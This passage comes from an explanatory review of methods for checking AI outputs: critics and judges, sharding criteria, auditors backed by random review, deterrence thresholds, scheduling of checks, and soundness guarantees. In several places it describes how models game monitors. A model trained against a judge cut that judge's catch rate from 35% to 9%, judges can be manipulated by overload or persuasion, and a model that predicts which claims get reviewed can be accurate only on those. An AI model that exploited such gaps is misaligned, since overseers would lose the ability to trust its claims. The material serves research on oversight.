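The judges in those two pairings also checked the solution much less often once they had a critique to read, and they treated the critic's opinion as evidence instead of a claim to check. Both problems appeared in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. With only five pairings, the pattern could also reflect some other difference between the models.

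Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and one critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. Before using critiques, a developer could have the critic and the judge separately grade some answers already known to be right or wrong. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, its critiques probably won't help.

However, a critic that can identify the right verdict may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic to classify solutions accurately. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the fixed judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

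### Giving each judge less to decide

Some judges miss errors because they have too many things to check at once. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria that experts had already graded. When the model judged all 116 in one call, its agreement with the experts (measured by kappa) was 0.60, and a much larger computing budget for that call made no difference. Dividing the criteria among separate calls with the same total budget raised agreement to 0.79.

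Dividing the criteria can make up for a weaker judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with divided criteria scored 0.75, the same as the stronger Opus 4.6 when it judged everything in one call with the full budget. In one comparison, though, judging criteria in groups of 32 scored higher than judging them one at a time (0.86 versus 0.73) and used about a twenty-third as much input text.

Division helped less when the judge could already handle the load. Opus 4.8 gained only 0.04 on legal documents, and on 22 questions about clinical trials only the weakest of three judges improved. Accuracy on simple fact checks did not decline as their number grew, so division had no loss to correct. Akinwande and colleagues also found that division protected judges against manipulation that relied on overloading them, but not against attempts to persuade them on each criterion separately.

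Every call in these tests received the whole submission. Splitting the submission between calls, as well as the decisions, may be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite an older experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### An auditor backed by random review

Debate still relies on the judge for every verdict. If a better check exists but costs too much to use every time, the developer needs a way to choose which answers get it. Agarwal and colleagues propose having a cheap model, called the auditor, choose most of them by flagging answers for an external judge. A program adds a hidden random share of the unflagged answers, selected only after each answer and the auditor's decision whether to flag it are final.

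Sending a random share of answers to the judge means that some of the errors the auditor missed get checked, and training can then penalise both the model that made the error and the auditor that let it through. Otherwise, an auditor that never flagged anything would never have its misses exposed. Answers that don't reach the judge don't count as verified.

Flagged answers are overrepresented among those reviewed, so the developer has to reweight the results. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge finds 60 of those wrong. The program also sends the judge a random 10% of the other 900, and 9 of those 90 are wrong. Of the 190 reviewed answers, 69 are wrong, or 36%. But each randomly chosen answer represents ten unflagged ones, so the estimated number of errors is 60 + 9 × 10 = 150, or 15% of all answers. With only 90 random reviews, the true figure could plausibly be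 anywhere from about 11% to 22%. Reweighting also can't correct the judge's mistakes.

The random share also matters because an auditor loses its incentive to look for errors as they become rare. Suppose an auditor gains 10 points for each error it catches and loses 1 point for each audit. Auditing is worthwhile only while more than 10% of answers are wrong. If the other model becomes more than 90% reliable, the auditor does better by not looking, and the other model can then gain from wrong answers again. A harsher penalty for wrong answers reduces the amount of auditing needed to deter them but doesn't change the 10% threshold. A program that reviews a fixed share of answers keeps doing so however rare errors become.

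Paying outsiders to find errors creates the same difficulty. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose that whoever submits a result should put up a bond, which a successful challenger can win. If the bond is $1,000, checking costs $60 and 5% of results are wrong, a challenger can expect to win $50 per check, a loss of $10. They suggest subsidising challengers in such cases. Their argument assumes that somebody can detect and demonstrate every error, and they report no experiments.

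Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested the random-review scheme either. In their simpler main experiment, one small model wrote programs or declined to answer, another wrote a test to expose a bug, and a benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was right. A controller changed both models' rewards during training according to how well each set of rewards had worked. Wrong programs fell from 62% of all responses to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the model also submitted fewer wrong programs than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run.

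### How much review deters a false claim?

Suppose a false claim earns a model 1 if it passes and costs it 9 if review catches it, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. Review catches 80% of the false claims it examines. If the developer reviews a randomly chosen share *s* of all claims, the expected reward for a false claim is:

(1 − 0.8*s*) × 1 − 0.8*s* × 9 = 1 − 8*s*

This is negative only when the developer reviews more than one claim in eight (*s* > 12.5%). The calculation is a version of a condition in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026). In general, if a false claim brings a gain of *V* when it goes uncaught and a loss of *L* when review catches it, and review catches a share *d* of the false claims it examines, the developer must review more than *V* / (*d*(*V* + *L*)) of all claims.

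| Penalty | False claims that review catches | Share the developer must review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | More than 12.5% |
| 1 | 80% | More than 62.5% |
| 9 | 35% | More than 28.6% |
| 9 | 9% | Impossible (more than 111%) |

The last two rows use the catch rates of Zhou's main judge before and after a model was trained to satisfy it. Before training, reviewing three claims in ten would have been enough to make false claims unprofitable. After training, reviewing every claim would not have been enough. The calculation therefore has to use the catch rate for the false claims the model makes now, not the rate from an earlier test.

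Heavy review can also discourage true claims. If the developer reviews half of all claims, a false one has an expected reward of −3. If review never rejects a true claim, the model does best to answer only when it is at least 75% sure. Mistaken rejections raise that threshold.

Badly trained auditors also weaken deterrence, which depends on penalising false claims more often than true ones. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of the false claims it reviews and 10% of the true ones. If an auditor sends the judge 10% of false claims and 80% of true ones, both kinds face an 8% chance of a penalty, so there is no deterrence. This can happen even when the judge is better than chance, as Agarwal and colleagues require.

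Penalties deter a language model from making false claims only if the developer trains it on the review's verdicts and the updates make similar false claims less likely. At a review rate of 12.5%, only one false claim in ten would bring a penalty and the other nine would bring a reward, so training would need many examples for the average to have its intended effect. A company that reviews a deployed model's claims but never trains the model on the results can correct the errors it finds but doesn't deter new ones. The model also mustn't be able to predict which claims will be reviewed, or it could learn to be accurate only on those.

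There is little experimental evidence that random review deters language models. Bańka and Chudziak had one GPT-4.1 agent propose trades and another approve them, with random audits of the first agent's claims. Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules in their main comparison, but this was also true without any audits. In two of the three reward settings they tried later, by their own formula, false reports would have increased the agent's expected reward even if every audit had caught them, yet bad approvals stayed below 1%. The audits therefore can't explain the good behaviour. The agents also only read about the rewards in their instructions and were never trained on them.

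### Where should scarce checks go?

When a process has many steps, a developer also has to decide when to check. Early checks can stop an error from spreading, while late ones catch errors that appeared along the way. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied a shared record with 16 entries, 14 of them wrong. At each ordinary update, a model read three random entries and wrote the value it thought was right at another random position. A check wrote the true value instead. Each run had 128 updates, 12 of which were checks.

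| Share of entries wrong at the end | Early checks | Evenly spread checks | Late checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | 29.8% | 69.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.7% | 59.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.4% | 42.4% | 30.6% |

In the mathematical model, each ordinary update copies the majority of three entries. Errors tend to spread when more than half of the entries are wrong and to die out when fewer than half are. A burst of early checks can bring the share of wrong entries below half, while widely spaced checks give errors time to return. Nine early checks are enough to do this on average, but the record then recovers only 52% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 23 checks, partly because random checks sometimes hit the same entry twice. Checking each of the 16 entries once would fix the whole record.

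The language models showed no clear difference between early or late checks and evenly spread ones. With 18 runs per schedule, the differences could all be chance. GPT-4.1 mini copied majorities almost perfectly and its averages resembled the model's, but GPT-4.1 nano often departed from the majority and had its lowest final error with late checks. Late checks also look worse when errors are averaged over the whole run instead of counted at the end. With GPT-4.1 mini, an average of 95% of entries were wrong during runs with late checks, compared with 40% with early ones. If other agents act on the record before the run ends, early checks would be more useful.

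Developers also have to choose between checking disagreements and checking at random. Split votes are more likely to be wrong in ordinary use, but Krishnamaneni calculated that random checks can do better when shared evidence misleads most of the models. That comparison involved no training. If models are trained with checks only on disagreements, an error that every model makes is never checked or penalized, so training would discourage only the errors that the models don't all share.

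A small random sample can reveal that models share errors, even if it is too small to deter them. Suppose models agree on 8,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. Checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, it takes 299 checks. At the 5% rate, the 59 checks would correct only about three of the 400 errors, but the developer can use each one found to decide what to search for. Deterring such errors at the payoffs in the earlier example would take more than 1,000 random checks of the same 8,000 answers.

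### Checks that hold for every strategy

Unlike deterrence, soundness doesn't depend on how a model responds to rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe a review in which a person repeatedly asks a model for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. The reviewer rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first. If each check has a known limit on how often a false claim can pass, the whole review has one too, whatever the model says. The reviewer can follow up on the model's answers, but the model mustn't be able to steer the review away from the random checks that provide the guarantee.

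More checks make a false claim less likely to pass but give a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. In the matrix test, a wrong product passes five rounds at most 3% of the time. If the model and reviewer complete each round correctly 98% of the time, a correct product passes all five rounds 90% of the time, but it passes 20 rounds only 67% of the time. The conference schedule is harder because it needs about 300 random checks. If the reviewer gets 99% of them right, a schedule with no conflicts would pass them all only 5% of the time.

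A judge model could take the reviewer's place only if its chance of passing a false claim had a limit that held for every strategy a claimant could use. None of the judge models in the experiments covered so far has such a limit. Their false-positive rates are averages, which training can raise. Debate doesn't provide a limit either. Researchers have proved that some forms of debate are sound against dishonest debaters, but those proofs define a human's judgments as correct, whereas Kenton's judge could be wrong about anything it read. A judge that solves the problem before seeing the proposed answer comes closer, but it will still pass a claimant that makes the same mistake.

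Proof checkers and randomised tests such as the matrix check can meet the requirement when software carries them out exactly, but only for claims that somebody has stated precisely. A language model can help by suggesting what to check next or explaining a step, as long as its judgement never counts as a passed check.
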